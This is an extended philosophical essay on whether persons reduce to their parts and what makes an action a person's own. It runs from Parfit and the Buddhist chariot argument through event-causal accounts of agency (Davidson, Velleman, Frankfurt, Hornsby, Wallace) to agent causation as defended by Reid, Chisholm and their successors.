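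Parfit's argument from actual patients rests on a disputed reading of them. His imagined case, My Division, does not depend on that reading, because the two people in it have separate bodies and plainly have separate minds. It assumes only that someone could survive with either half of their brain. The patient BT also gives reductionism some support. A centimetre of nerve fibre seems to have been enough for him to act as one person on every test, which is what we would expect if being one person depends on how much passes between the parts. A believer in souls can reply that the soul needs the fibre to do its work. But de Haan and colleagues also mention that a patient might have something between one point of view and two. That is much easier to imagine if being one person depends on connections, which come in degrees, than if it depends on having a soul.

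### The chariot

Buddhist philosophers reached a version of reductionism long before Parfit. *The Questions of King Milinda*, an ancient Indian dialogue between a Greek king and a monk, begins with the monk saying that people call him Nāgasena but that no person can be found there. The king asks who wears the monk's robes and keeps his vows. If there is no person, he says, killing Nāgasena would not be murder, and nobody does good or evil deeds.

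Nāgasena asks how the king got there, and the king says he came in a chariot. Nāgasena asks whether the chariot is the pole, the axle, the wheels or the framework, and the king says no to each. So it seems that there is no chariot and the king has lied. The king answers, in the translation reprinted in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 2*, that because it has all these parts it comes under "the designation in common use" of chariot. Nāgasena congratulates him and says the same is true of "Nāgasena". The king has not lied about his journey, so by the same reasoning the monk can keep his vows.

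Indian Philosophy Blog's *Buddhaghosa on seeing things as they are (1)* (2018) summarises the claim as being that one can speak of oneself as a convention, though ultimately no person is found. Later Buddhists developed this into a theory of two kinds of truth. Hidalgo follows the interpretation of the philosopher Mark Siderits, which other scholars dispute:

- A statement is ultimately true if it corresponds to the facts and does not assert or presuppose that any conceptual fiction exists.
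- A statement is conventionally true if it uses conceptual fictions and reliably leads to successful practice.

Chariots and persons are conceptual fictions on this view because all wholes are. If a whole existed, it would be either identical with its parts or distinct from them. It cannot be identical with them, because it is one and they are many. If it is distinct from them, it contributes nothing of its own, because it seems to get all its properties from them. Merricks uses very similar reasoning but, unlike the Buddhists, exempts people. According to the Abhidharma school, only a stream of tiny particular qualities, such as a bit of heat, redness or pain, ultimately exists.

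The best-known statement of what this means for action is a verse in the *Visuddhimagga*, a meditation manual by the fifth-century monk Buddhaghosa. In Ānandajoti's translation (*Emptiness in the Visuddhimagga*, 2011), the verse says there is "no doer of the deed" and no one who experiences the result, only things that roll on. Buddhaghosa was quoting earlier teachers, who were arguing against other Indian philosophers. In the blog post *‘No Doer of a Deed’*, the Buddhist teacher Titmuss points out that the Buddha says nothing of the kind in the early discourses, and objects, as the king did, that if there were deeds without a doer, nobody would be responsible for anything.

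Siderits answers it with the two kinds of truth. "The woman took the cup" is conventionally true, while "These elements caused those elements" is ultimately true. Siderits (2008) argues that we get into trouble only when we mix the vocabulary for persons with the vocabulary for the parts to which persons reduce, as in "the elements did it, so she didn't." He uses this mainly to argue that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine the elements. The Buddhist texts can be read in other ways. Rick Repetti's critical review, *Buddhist Reductionism and Free Will* (2012), contrasts Siderits's reading with Charles Goodman's view that Buddhists should be determinists who deny free will.

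The two vocabularies cannot be completely separate, however. By convention, the woman acts when she reaches for the cup, but not when someone jogs her elbow and she knocks it over. If nothing among the elements explained this difference, the convention would be arbitrary. Siderits accepts that whenever a conventional truth is useful, some ultimate truth explains why. For instance, holding people responsible can change what they do next, but blaming the woman for the jogged elbow would not change how her arm responds to a shove.

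### Johnston's objection

Both Parfit and the Buddhists say that persons do not matter in themselves. According to Hidalgo, the philosopher Mark Johnston read Parfit as assuming that if one fact consists in others, only those other facts can matter. Since being the same person consists in facts about memory, intention and the body, only those facts would matter. Johnston objected that if materialism is true, everything consists in facts about particles, which do not matter in themselves, so by the same principle nothing matters. He concluded that the principle is false and that a whole can have value that does not come from its parts. For example, a great painting can matter for its own sake even if the paint and canvas do not.

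Parfit replied by restricting the principle to cases where the connection is conceptual. If we know that there is a small group of trees on a hill, we learn nothing new when someone tells us that there is a copse there. Similarly, if we knew everything about a person's future body and mind, we would learn nothing more from being told that she will survive. Particles are different, because someone could know where all of a man's particles are and still have a lot to learn about him.

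Johnston did not think this helped. The meaning of "copse" settles whether a copse is anything beyond its trees, but the meaning of "person" does not settle whether we have souls. Parfit himself had said that good evidence of reincarnation would have counted against reductionism. So reductionism is a discovery about the world, not a truth about concepts, and the restricted principle does not apply to it. Hidalgo thinks Johnston wins this exchange.

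He also thinks that the Buddhist version avoids this problem. Buddhists deny that anything ultimately consists in anything else, so they do not say that persons consist in other things. They say that persons are a useful fiction, like the boundary between the Atlantic and the Pacific, and that we choose such conventions for their results. Things can still matter on this view because pain and pleasure ultimately exist, and pain is bad even if, strictly speaking, it is nobody's pain.

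Hidalgo claims only that the Buddhist view does better against Johnston, and he leaves open whether it has worse problems of its own. One drawback is that if only pain and pleasure and perhaps a few other qualities matter, then promises, rights and friendships matter only for their effects. Likewise, we would be right to call the woman the author of her decision only because a society that keeps track of decisions this way suffers less. Many people will feel that she deserves thanks for the tea because she made it, whether or not thanking people is a good policy.

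Johnston's point about paintings also bears on action. Anyone who says that only a person's parts can do anything relies on a principle very like the one about value that Johnston attacked. Collins's clock is a counterexample to the principle about action, as the painting is to the principle about value.

### No one acts, or this is what acting is

Parfit distinguished his view from the claim, which he attributed to some Buddhists, that there are really no persons, only bodies, brains and experiences. A nation consists of people living together in certain ways on a territory, but we still accept that France exists. Hidalgo replies that Buddhists can also say that persons exist, as a conventional truth, and finds it hard to see where the two sides disagree. Parfit wrote that a person is the subject of her experiences "because of the way in which we talk".

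The difference may be partly one of emphasis. People stopped believing in witches when they found out that nobody had a witch's powers, but they went on believing in heat when they found out that it is the motion of molecules. If a doer has to be an owner without parts, who could be moved from one stream of experience to another, then reductionists of every kind agree that there is no doer. Buddhists have a reason to say so, since they think that we suffer because we cling to such an owner. But when the woman says that she took the cup, she need not be talking about an owner like that, any more than the king was saying that his chariot was something besides the wheels, axle and pole in working order.

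The verse denies that there is a doer but still speaks of a deed, which makes it hard to hold that no one acts. A jogged elbow is an event but not a deed. Someone who accepts deeds without a doer therefore has to find the difference in how the events are connected, for instance in whether an intention led to the movement. That connection is most of what people meant by saying that someone did it.

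Denying that the woman exists is even harder to defend. If there are no acts either, then nobody has ever concluded that no one acts, and nobody could be right or wrong to accept that conclusion. This does not prove the view false, but it leaves little reason to prefer it to the view that a person acts when the events that make her up are connected in a certain way.

A reductionist who takes this view still has to say what the connection is. The woman's digestion belongs to the same body as her wish for tea, and so does a craving for a cigarette that she has been trying to resist all morning. If the craving moves her hand to the packet, the cause is inside her, but she may say with some justification that she did not decide to do it.

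## Which of the events inside a person add up to the person deciding?

When the woman's craving moves her hand to the cigarettes, something inside her causes the movement. The same is true when she decides on tea and reaches for the tin. Anyone who thinks that a person is only a body, a brain and a series of connected events needs to explain how the two cases differ. Most attempts begin with Donald Davidson's event-causal account, according to which a movement is an action if events such as coming to want something cause it in the right way.

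### Reasons as causes

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Davidson held that a person's reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude, such as wanting, and a belief. For example, a woman reaches for a tin because she wants tea and believes that reaching for the tin is a way to get it. She may have other reasons to reach for it too, and Davidson thought that the reason she acts on is the one that causes her to reach.

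Some critics said that wants and beliefs are lasting states, so they could not cause an action at a particular moment. Davidson replied that coming to want something and noticing something are both events. A driver may have wanted all day to get home safely, but he raises his arm to signal when he notices his turn coming up.

In a later essay, *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson explained why he didn't name choosing as the cause. Choosing is sometimes an action that people take before another, and then we can ask whether the person was free to choose, just as we can ask whether they were free to act. Coming to want tea is not something the woman does, so her action can start from events that are not actions, much as a decision-maker can consist of parts that do not decide.

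### The climber's grip

The words "in the right way" are hard to replace with anything more exact. Davidson borrows a case from the philosopher Daniel Bennett, in which a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man's desire to kill the victim led to the death, yet it is doubtful that he killed him intentionally. David Armstrong suggested that the chain of causes must roughly match the agent's plan, and this man planned to kill with a bullet.

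Davidson then describes a case in which the causal chain goes wrong inside the agent. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hand loosens. He had a reason to let go, and the reason caused him to let go, but he never chose to and did not do it intentionally.

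Requiring that the climber also want to loosen his hold does not help, because that want could unnerve him too. Davidson still thought that a reason has to cause the action it explains, but he wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause it.

Now consider a second climber, who lets go on purpose. If his partner shouts that he has found a ledge, the second climber can tighten his grip again, but the first climber's fingers will slip whatever he hears. So perhaps a movement is an action only if the person's wants and beliefs keep guiding it while it happens. But even a movement guided in this way may not seem to be the person's own.

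### The quarrel

In 1992 David Velleman described a man who arranges to meet an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had hardened over the previous weeks into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had sharpened his replies. His desires caused a decision, and the decision caused what he said, with no attack of nerves along the way. Yet he may believe that he neither made the decision nor carried it out, and say that his resentment was speaking, not he.

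Velleman concluded that the event-causal account, as Davidson left it, describes mental states that produce movements but leaves out the person who acts. He compared the problem of finding "an agent at work amid the workings of the mind" to the mind-body problem, in which we look for a mind at work in the body. Philosophers often call Velleman's problem the problem of the disappearing agent, though Derk Pereboom uses that name for a different problem, about decisions that earlier events leave open.

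Speaks (2004), in *Velleman's self-referential theory of action*, explains that Velleman still wanted a reduction, but a better one that identifies something in the mind that does what we think of the agent as doing.

### The addict

Suppose a man addicted to heroin wants to inject it but also wants to stay clean, and tonight he injects it. Both desires are inside him. On Davidson's account, he injected the heroin for a reason, because one of those desires caused him to do it. But the man himself says the craving got the better of him.

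Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, thought that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients better, while making sure that he can never take it. An addict might go further and want his wish to stay clean to be the desire that actually moves him. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. When the craving moves the addict instead, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own.

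Frankfurt calls an addict a wanton if he has the same conflicting desires but does not care which one he acts on. A willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt held that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though the craving would have moved him anyway.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is still only a desire. The addict could be indifferent to it, or as estranged from it as he is from his craving. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, there is no obvious place to stop. If it doesn't, we need to know why it has an authority that the craving lacks. Frankfurt could say that the addict *identifies* with it, but if identifying is something else he does, we still haven't explained what it is for him to do something.

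Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, focused on what a person values. A squash player who is losing badly may have an urge to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. The source of a want matters, since someone can want to eat because she is hungry or because she judges that she needs the nourishment. On this view, an addict's action is unfree because his own motives keep him from what he values most.

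Velleman thought people can be estranged from their values as well as from their desires. Watson describes a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil, and takes him to be estranged from those desires. But if the man had learned his horror of them as a frightened child, he might say years later that the desires had always been his and the horror had not.

Velleman's own solution depends on finding a motive that nobody can stand back from in this way. When someone reviews her motives, whatever plays her role as reviewer cannot itself be under review. Velleman thought that only the desire to act in accordance with reasons meets this condition, because anyone who asked whether to keep that desire would be looking for reasons, and so would already be relying on it. By "reasons" he meant considerations that make an action intelligible to the person who does it.

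This motive can add its force to another motive and so determine what happens. When we say that a person weighed her desires and chose between them, we are describing what this motive does, and Velleman infers that when the motive does it, she does it. Kim similarly identified intentions with brain states by the role they play.

In the addict, the desire to act for reasons presumably favours staying clean, and the craving overpowers it, so taking the drug is less than fully his doing. But taking it may make perfect sense to him, since he knows that he is an addict, that the drug will stop the shaking and that he takes it every night. If the desire is to do whatever he finds intelligible, it could just as well support the craving. If it is to do what he has the *best* reason to do, it supports staying clean, but Speaks points out that people can lose that desire and still be agents.

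Michael Bratman gave a similar role to plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson at first thought that an intention consists of a desire and a matching belief. Bratman argued that intentions are separate from desires and beliefs, and that some are standing policies about how to reason. Under such a policy, one treats a certain aim as providing reasons when one deliberates, and does so because of the policy (Hornsby 2004, *Agency and Actions*).

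The addict might adopt a policy of giving his craving no weight. Under this policy, when he considers visiting a friend who sells heroin, he does not count the relief he would get as a reason to go. If he goes anyway because of the craving, his policy has not governed what he does.

Watson's objection seems to apply here too, since a policy is one more state in the man's head. Bratman can reply that policies help make the man the same person over time. His view of persons is much like Parfit's, on which overlapping psychological ties make someone the same person from one day to the next. A policy adopted on Monday and kept on Friday is such a tie, so it has a claim to represent the man that a passing urge lacks. An addiction also lasts from Monday to Friday, but the craving merely comes back, while a policy helps to organise the man's week around what he decided.

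Jennifer Hornsby doubts that many people have policies about which considerations to count as reasons and why. If a considerate woman had a policy at all, Hornsby says, it would probably be "Be considerate". She also denies that self-determination switches on whenever a special state produces an action.

### Was the agent ever missing?

Hornsby's main objection is that all these philosophers are looking for an agent who was never missing. In *Agency and Alienation* (2004) she argues that an action is an event of somebody's doing something, so anyone who has picked out an action has normally picked out an agent. If we start with events that include no people and then ask which event is the agent, no answer can be right. She says that Velleman's motive "brings too little too late". Whole human beings act, not the occupants of their minds, and they are already involved in whatever leads up to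 their actions.

She thinks David Hume shows where the search for these events leads. Hume learned from anatomy that the will acts first on nerves and "animal spirits" and reaches the limb only through a chain of events. He concluded that we have no power to move our limbs, only a power to move these hidden things. On that view, the woman cannot reach for her cup and can only move something in her head that she has never heard of.

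Hornsby wants an account of action based on capacities instead of inner parts. On her account, a person raises her arm intentionally if she tries to raise it and, in doing so, exercises her capacity to raise it, so that the arm goes up because she tries. If a neuroscientist detects her attempt and then makes the arm rise himself, it still rises because she tried, but she has not exercised her capacity. The climber whose hand slips has not exercised his capacity to let go of a rope either. Hornsby admits that her account is circular, since it uses the idea of being able to raise one's arm to say what raising it is, but she isn't trying to reduce action to anything else.

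She holds that the addict acts when he injects the drug, and that the man who quarrelled with his friend acted too. The resentment was his, even if he wishes it were not. She contrasts such cases with anarchic hand syndrome, a rare condition in which someone's hand moves against her will. The addict falls short of the ideal of a person who reflects, controls herself and puts her heart into what she does, and people fall short of it by degrees. A woman who buys the evening paper on her way from the office to the bus expresses no deep values and deliberates very little, but her agency is not defective.

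Hornsby also denies that agents cause their actions, which separates her from philosophers who treat agents as irreducible causes of their actions. When a tea drinker puts her cup on the table, she causes the cup to be there, but she does not also cause her putting it there.

Some of Hornsby's points are hard to answer. It would be odd if the event-causal account were true of depressed and addicted people but not of anyone else, as Velleman seems to think. Her example of a person who lets the telephone ring because she doesn't want to be disturbed is less of a problem. The person's desire doesn't cause any movement, but a defender of the event-causal account can say that it causes her to stay where she is. We accept that failing to water a plant can kill it, and if absences can be causes, they can probably be effects as well.

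Hornsby's case against reduction itself is weaker. Velleman asked how mental states and events, however connected, could amount to a person's causing something, and Hornsby answers, "They cannot." She imagines someone who learns everything about the nerve impulses behind an arm movement from an account that never mentions an organism, and is still puzzled about what it is to raise an arm. Leibniz's visitor to the mill is in much the same position. We may fail to find a person on a list of events even though those events, connected as they are, make up her acting. We can also ask what a capacity consists in. If one woman can raise her arm and another is paralysed, the difference is in their nerves and muscles.

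### Grounding

Robert H. Wallace, in *Agency: Let's Mind What's Fundamental*, agrees that the agent is missing from the usual event-causal accounts but thinks a reductionist can put her back. He says reductionists usually explain what it is for someone to exercise an ability to act, namely for the right mental events to cause her movement. He thinks they also have to explain how this makes *her* the one who acts, which they usually don't do.

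Attempts to reduce an agent's role in an action to the role of the mental states that cause it seem to face a dilemma. The agent could contribute by being identical with those states, but a person is not a set of mental states. Or she could contribute something beyond what the states contribute, but then the reduction has failed.

Wallace's solution is grounding, the relation between a thing and the more basic things it exists in virtue of. A ballet is not separate from its dancers' movements, though it is not identical with the dancers. Similarly, he says, when the right mental events cause a person's movements, this grounds her exercise of her agency, which in turn grounds her being an agent. She also has a body, so the mental events are not all that she is.

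He compares grounding with two older ways of reducing agents. One is to paraphrase "she decided" as a sentence about her mental states. But if the two sentences are equivalent, the paraphrase doesn't settle whether we have eliminated the agent or shown that she exists. The other is to say that the agent supervenes on the mental events, but that leaves us to explain why she does. With grounding, the events explain the agent and she does not explain them. She still exists, just as a ballet exists even though it depends on its dancers.

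This shows that a reductionist doesn't have to deny that people act. It doesn't show which mental events ground an agent, and a critic may suspect that the word "grounding" only labels the position Wallace needs. Wallace says more when he discusses cases where a person's agency goes wrong.

In such cases, Wallace suggests, the process that produces the movement does not overlap enough with the rest of the person's psychology, as shown by the fact that most of her other attitudes do not affect it. The climber's fear loosens his hand so directly that nothing else he thinks or cares about can make a difference. Wallace's other example is a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who has to check the leftmost knob on his gas stove. The compulsion takes hold because he cares about his family's safety, and sometimes he even approves of checking, but he would check whether he approved or not. What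 he cares about can still affect how he checks. For instance, he may take care not to drop a hot pan on the cat.

On Wallace's view, an addict who would inject the drug whatever he valued, planned or had promised is not fully the agent of the injection. Wallace therefore does not need to ask which of the addict's desires is the real him. The addict's feeling that the craving is alien is evidence that he is not fully the agent, but it is not what makes this true. Wallace thinks freedom and responsibility diminish by degrees as the process that produces an action becomes more independent of the rest of the person.

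A vow is a difficult case for this view. Suppose the addict has sworn never to touch heroin again and refuses to reconsider, however good the arguments for using it seem. His refusal is almost as insensitive to his other attitudes as the craving was, yet it looks like one of his best moments as an agent. Wallace could say that the vow came from everything the addict cares about and that he could still revise it when he is calmer. That seems right, but it means we have to look at a process's history as well as how it works in the moment.

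### A special part or the right organisation

The two climbers are good evidence that no list of inner parts can be enough to make up a decision. The man who slips and the man who lets go on purpose may have the same want and the same belief, and both may also want to act for reasons. They differ in how these states are connected to their hands.

The right organisation might still need to include one special part. If that part looked over the addict's desires, judged them and picked one, it would be a homunculus, and we would have to ask how *it* decides. Velleman's motive avoids this regress because it only adds its strength to other motives, which is much less than the addict himself does.

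But why should the motive's influence count as the man's own when the craving's does not? If the reason is that the motive connects his actions to the rest of his beliefs, memories and plans, then those connections make the decision his, and another mechanism that made them would also make it his. If there is no such reason, the motive is just one desire among others, and Watson's objection applies to it.

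The same goes for second-order desires and standing policies. A person can act without them, as the woman buying her newspaper probably does. They matter because they let more of a person influence what she does. An addict who has thought about his craving and made plans against it, for example, has more ways to stop himself than a wanton.

This helps explain how agency can come in degrees. In *Reasons-Responsiveness, Action and Control*, Hu (2020) defends an event-causal account in which agency ranges from basic voluntary control to actions that deserve praise or blame, and acting freely means being able to respond to reasons. An addict who would put the needle away if his daughter came into the room can respond to at least one reason, so he has more control over the injection than an addict who would carry on in front of her.

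## Must a person be a cause that cannot be broken down into events?

Philosophers who follow Davidson try to explain a person's agency by the events inside her. Thomas Reid would have disagreed, because he held that only beings that can think and will, never events, are causes in the strict sense. If he was right, no arrangement of wants, plans and nerve impulses amounts to the woman's reaching for her tea. She reaches only if she herself, a thing that lasts through all these events, brings the movement about.

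### Reid on power

Reid published this view in 1788. In *Active Power in General*, the first of five essays, he argued that we get the idea of "active power", the power to produce change, from ourselves. We see compass needles swing and plants grow, but we never see the power behind these changes. We are aware of exerting power only when we move our limbs or direct our thoughts.

Reid thought that a power to do something must include a power not to do it, because something that can go only one way is under necessity, which he took to be the opposite of power. So wherever there is power, something must determine whether it is used, and Reid could conceive of nothing but a will that would do this. A will also needs understanding, because nobody can will a thing without some idea of what it is. He concluded that very probably only beings with will and understanding have active power, and so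 only they are efficient causes.

Reid also argued, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, that a person who has power over an end has power over whatever she must do to reach it. The woman must choose the tea in order to take it, so if taking it is in her power, choosing it is too. Followers of Thomas Hobbes objected that this makes no sense, because to have power over her choice she would have to choose to choose, and so on forever. Reid answered in *The Liberty of Moral Agents* that a choice is an effect, so something must have caused it, and it is as easy to suppose that the woman caused it as that something else did.

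The theory implies that nothing in lifeless nature truly causes anything. When a magnet makes a compass needle swing, a sailor says that the magnet did it, and a follower of Descartes says that a stream of fine matter did. Reid sided with the follower of Newton, who admits that he does not know the cause and looks only for the law. Reid also denied that laws act. In a letter to his cousin James Gregory, he wrote that the executioner hangs a criminal according to the law, but the law hangs nobody. Matter, in his view, "can only be an instrument in the hands of a real cause". He thought nobody could find out whether God moves the needle directly or leaves it to lesser agents.

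Reid allowed scientists to speak of causes in a looser sense. In his letters to Gregory and Lord Kames, which *Natural Philosophy and the Use of Causal Terminology* examines, he calls a law of nature the "physical cause" of what happens according to it. Samuel Clarke had said something similar about falling stones, but few philosophers today would agree with either of them. Reid's reasoning doesn't require us to agree, because it shows at most that we cannot imagine a two-way power without a will. Water seems to have a power to dissolve sugar even though it has no power not to.

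Alvarez (2010), in *Thomas Reid*, points out that the theory also makes it uncertain whether we move our own bodies. Reid thought that a person moves her arm by causing a volition, or act of will, after which the arm goes up. But he admitted that some unknown agent might bring about the movement after she wills it. He replied that this makes no difference to praise and blame, which depend on what she willed. That may be so, but a theory of human action should at least leave no doubt that people can move their own bodies.

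Alvarez also thinks the Hobbesian objection still applies to Reid's view. Reid held that people cause their volitions by exerting active power, and that every exertion of active power needs a volition, so every volition needs an earlier one. Reid's defenders say he made an exception for volitions. But if the woman can cause a volition without first willing to, it is hard to see why she cannot move her hand without first willing to. Alvarez proposes dropping the volitions and Reid's belief that matter is inert. On this version, the woman is a living body with the power to move at will, and she directly causes her hand to move.

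### Chisholm's dilemma

Chisholm's lecture *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964) revived agent causation. It considers a man who shoots someone. If the man's beliefs and desires caused him to fire, and he was not responsible for having them, then he could no more have held back than a badly built dam can hold back a flood. If nothing caused the shot, then nobody is responsible for it. Chisholm concluded that if the man is responsible, some event in the shooting was caused by the man himself and not by other events.

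Chisholm, unlike Reid, accepted that floods cause dams to break. He used the medieval term "transeunt causation" for one event's causing another, and "immanent causation" for an agent's causing an event. In the woman's case, her hand moves the cup, her muscles move her hand, and events in her brain make her muscles contract. These are all cases of transeunt causation. But on his view, at least one event along the way, presumably in her brain, happened because she caused it and not because of any earlier event.

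It sounds odd to say that she does something to her brain, when she may not know she has one. Chisholm replied that people make many things happen without doing them in the ordinary sense. A man who picks up a stick also moves air and frees blades of grass that the stick had pressed down, and he may not know it.

Chisholm found another objection harder. If the woman had to do something in order to cause the brain event, we would need to know what caused that. So he said that she caused the brain event but that there was nothing she did to cause it. It is then hard to say how her causing it differs from its just happening, and his only answer was that in one case she caused it. He added that causation between events is no clearer, since nobody can say what we add to "the flood came and then the dam broke" when we say that the flood broke the dam.

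The two cases are not quite alike, though. We can learn something about the flood by looking at similar dams that had no flood. But the woman, her brain, her wants and her surroundings are all present whether she causes the event in her brain or it just happens, so an observer could not use this kind of comparison to find out which had occurred.

The experience of acting doesn't rule out that events within a person cause her actions. Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, reports that philosophers such as Terry Horgan appeal to what acting is like. When someone raises her arm, it doesn't feel as if a wish occurs and makes the arm go up. It feels as if she raises it. This is a fair description, but people don't feel their motor neurons firing either, so a cause can be at work without being felt.

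### Irreducible but made of parts

Agent causation does not require a person to be a soul or some other thing without parts. Timothy O'Connor, in *Persons and Causes* (2000), argues that a person is made entirely of physical parts, but that when matter is organised in certain complex ways, the whole gains powers that the powers of the parts do not account for. One of these is the power to form an intention without being determined to do so. As with Collins's clock, the power belongs to the whole and not to any part, but on O'Connor's view nobody could work it out from the parts.

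Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), extends the idea to other animals. She thinks that when an animal moves itself, the whole animal settles how its body will move, and that this is possible only if the past had not already settled it. This power doesn't require deep reflection. A cat that crosses a room is doing something, and the movements of its cells are part of what it does. Because animals have parts, an agent of this kind is even further from being a soul.

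According to Randolph Clarke's *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”* (2019), a composite thing may depend on its parts for its existence and still be a cause in its own right, meaning that its causing something does not consist in events causing something. We say that water dissolves sugar and that wrecking balls knock down walls. Some philosophers, including E. J. Lowe, take such statements literally and hold that all causation is fundamentally causation by lasting things. John Hyman thinks that causation by things and causation by events depend on each other.

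If Lowe is right, the woman is an irreducible cause, but so is a teaspoon. Lowe's view also does little to settle who moved the cup. Her neurons are lasting things too, so they would also be irreducible causes, and we would still have to ask whether they left any causal role for her. Anyone who believes in agent causation and wants to set people or animals apart has to say that causation works differently in them than everywhere else. Clarke thinks there is a reasonable presumption against any such exception, which a good argument would have to overcome.

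### Why now?

The philosopher C. D. Broad raised a difficulty in a 1934 lecture. Suppose the woman reaches for the cup at four o'clock. She also existed at three, at noon, and last year. If the whole cause of her reach is the woman, and not anything that happened to her or in her, then nothing in the cause explains why she reached at four. An event can explain the timing of another event because it has a time of its own, but Broad thought a lasting thing could not.

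Reid's view suggests an answer. He said that a cause must exert its power as well as have it, and the woman exerted hers at four. But the exertion looks like an event, and we can ask why it happened then. If she caused it, Broad's question applies again, and if nothing caused it, she doesn't seem to control when she acts.

Radioactive decay suggests that a thing can do something at one moment rather than another for no reason. An atom may last for centuries and then decay, and physicists don't think anything in the atom explains why it decayed on that particular day. But there is usually a reason for when people act, as when the woman reached at four because the tea was ready.

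A more promising approach is to treat both the person and events as causes. Himmelreich discusses an earlier proposal by Randolph Clarke, from 1993, on which the woman's reasons cause her movement, and she causes herself to act on those reasons rather than others. Smelling the tea then explains why she reached at four, and her own causal role explains why she acted on her wish for tea rather than her wish to finish her letter. This answers most of Broad's objection by admitting that the woman isn't the whole cause, which makes it more pressing to know exactly what she contributes.

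### What the power adds to reasons

Reid compared motives to advocates pleading before a judge, who decides the case however well or badly they argue. He also attacked the claim that people always act on their strongest motive. The claim is empty if the only way to identify the strongest motive is to see which one the person acted on.

Thomas Reid suggested two ways of measuring a motive's strength without looking at which motive wins. We can judge an appetite by how much effort it takes to resist, and a rational motive by how far it serves our duty and our real happiness. An addict's craving is then stronger by the first test, and his reason to stay clean is stronger by the second. Whichever test we use, people sometimes act on the weaker motive. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks it obvious that the strongest motive always wins. But a defender of event causation doesn't need that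 claim, and can say that whichever motive won had more influence in the circumstances, for reasons that a psychologist could investigate.

Reid avoids positing a homunculus because his judge is the woman, not something inside her head. But a judge in court has reasons for the verdict, and if the woman chooses tea over coffee, we can ask what her reasons were. If they were her motives, the judge seems to add nothing to the advocates. If she had no reasons beyond the motives, her power to choose explains that she chose but not why she chose tea.

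Chisholm accepted much of this. He held that no list of a person's beliefs and desires ever implies what she will set out to do, and that in this strict sense "there can be no science of man". He wanted to keep Leibniz's idea that motives "incline without necessitating", and he illustrated it with a public official who would never ask for a bribe but could not turn one down if he found the money waiting behind his garage. Chisholm said a motive inclines the official without necessitating if he can resist bringing something about but cannot resist letting it happen. This definition fits the official, but the woman who prefers tea could easily resist tea in both ways, so by this definition her preference does not even incline her, though it is obviously why she is drinking tea.

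### Evenly balanced motives

Pereboom thinks only an irreducible agent could play a certain role in free decisions. He is arguing against event-causal libertarians (the name is not political), who hold that only events cause a free decision and that these events leave more than one decision open.

Pereboom discusses Robert Kane's example of a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to work. She has moral reasons to stop and help, and selfish reasons to hurry on. Suppose that these motives are equally strong, so that each decision has a 50% chance. Then her motives don't settle which decision she makes, where "settling" is Pereboom's term for determining which decision occurs and making the difference to it. But on this view, the only causes are events, such as her having these motives. So nothing settles which decision she makes. In particular, *she* doesn't, and Pereboom concludes that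 she lacks the control she would need to deserve praise or blame. An even balance is the clearest case, but the same problem arises if the chances are 80% and 20%.

Mark Balaguer replies by imagining that God rewinds the world a hundred times to just before such a decision. The person would choose each way about fifty times, but the person would be the one choosing every time. Pereboom does not dispute that we would say this. On an event-causal view, though, "she chose to help" has to mean that events such as her concern for the victim caused the decision. Events such as her worry about being late could equally have caused the opposite decision, and none of these events settles which decision she makes.

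Randolph Clarke thinks that if nothing has already settled whether an agent will help, she settles it by deciding to help. In the ordinary sense of "settle", she doesn't have to do anything more. If Pereboom insists that only an irreducible agent can settle things, he is assuming what he set out to prove.

An obvious objection is that if a person's causing something consists in events causing something, she can't settle what those events leave open. Clarke denies this. He suggests thinking of a decision as the *causing* of an intention, not as a further event that her motives cause. Her motives might have been there without causing that intention, so they don't settle the matter by themselves. Their causing it settles the matter, and this causing is her decision.

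Pereboom replies that Clarke is answering a different question. A decision's occurrence settles whether the agent decided only by making it true that she did, just as a coin's landing heads settles whether it landed heads. Pereboom is asking about control, which the event-causal libertarian takes to be a matter of what causes what. A decision doesn't cause itself, so its occurrence can't be how the agent controls it.

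This seems right, but it isn't clear that an irreducible agent has more control. Clarke asks us to suppose that the woman, as a lasting thing, causes her decision, and that nothing in the past determined that she would. Then in some possible world with exactly the same past, she causes the opposite decision. The difference between the two worlds still looks like luck. Pereboom replies that it isn't luck, because her control lies in the causing itself. But if he can say this about the woman, Clarke can say something similar about her motives when they cause one decision and might have caused the other. Agent causation gives us someone to credit with the outcome, but it doesn't make it easier to understand why she made this decision rather than the other.

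The argument also has less force against people who think that earlier events determine our decisions. As Pereboom notes, they can say that motives rarely balance exactly, and that when they do, a person can use something like a mental throw of the dice. The device that finds the tea would need no special part for this, because random errors in its detectors would eventually push it toward one of the tins even if they looked exactly alike.

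Pereboom uses a case of evenly balanced reasons against Velleman, who identified the agent's role with the desire to act for the best reasons. That desire cannot break a tie, because neither side has better reasons. But a man who is torn between two cities and simply picks one still seems to have acted.

### The agent and her states as causes together

Himmelreich separates Pereboom's problem from a more general one, which arises however the chances stand: whether the woman or her intention put the cup in her hand. He argues that the two answers conflict only if we assume that the woman and her intention are distinct, that they belong to different levels, and that causes at different levels exclude one another. This is how Kim's exclusion argument set the mind against the brain, and the possible replies correspond:

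| Reply to the exclusion argument | Corresponding view of the agent |
|---|---|
| Only the mental state is the cause. | Only the agent is the cause, as Taylor held. |
| The mental state is the brain state. | The agent's role is that of certain of her own states, as in Velleman. |
| The mental state has no effects. | The agent causes nothing, and only her states do. |
| Mental and physical states are causes of different kinds. | The agent shapes or sustains the action, and her states set it off. |
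| Both are causes, because the exclusion principle is false. | The woman and her intention both cause the reach. |

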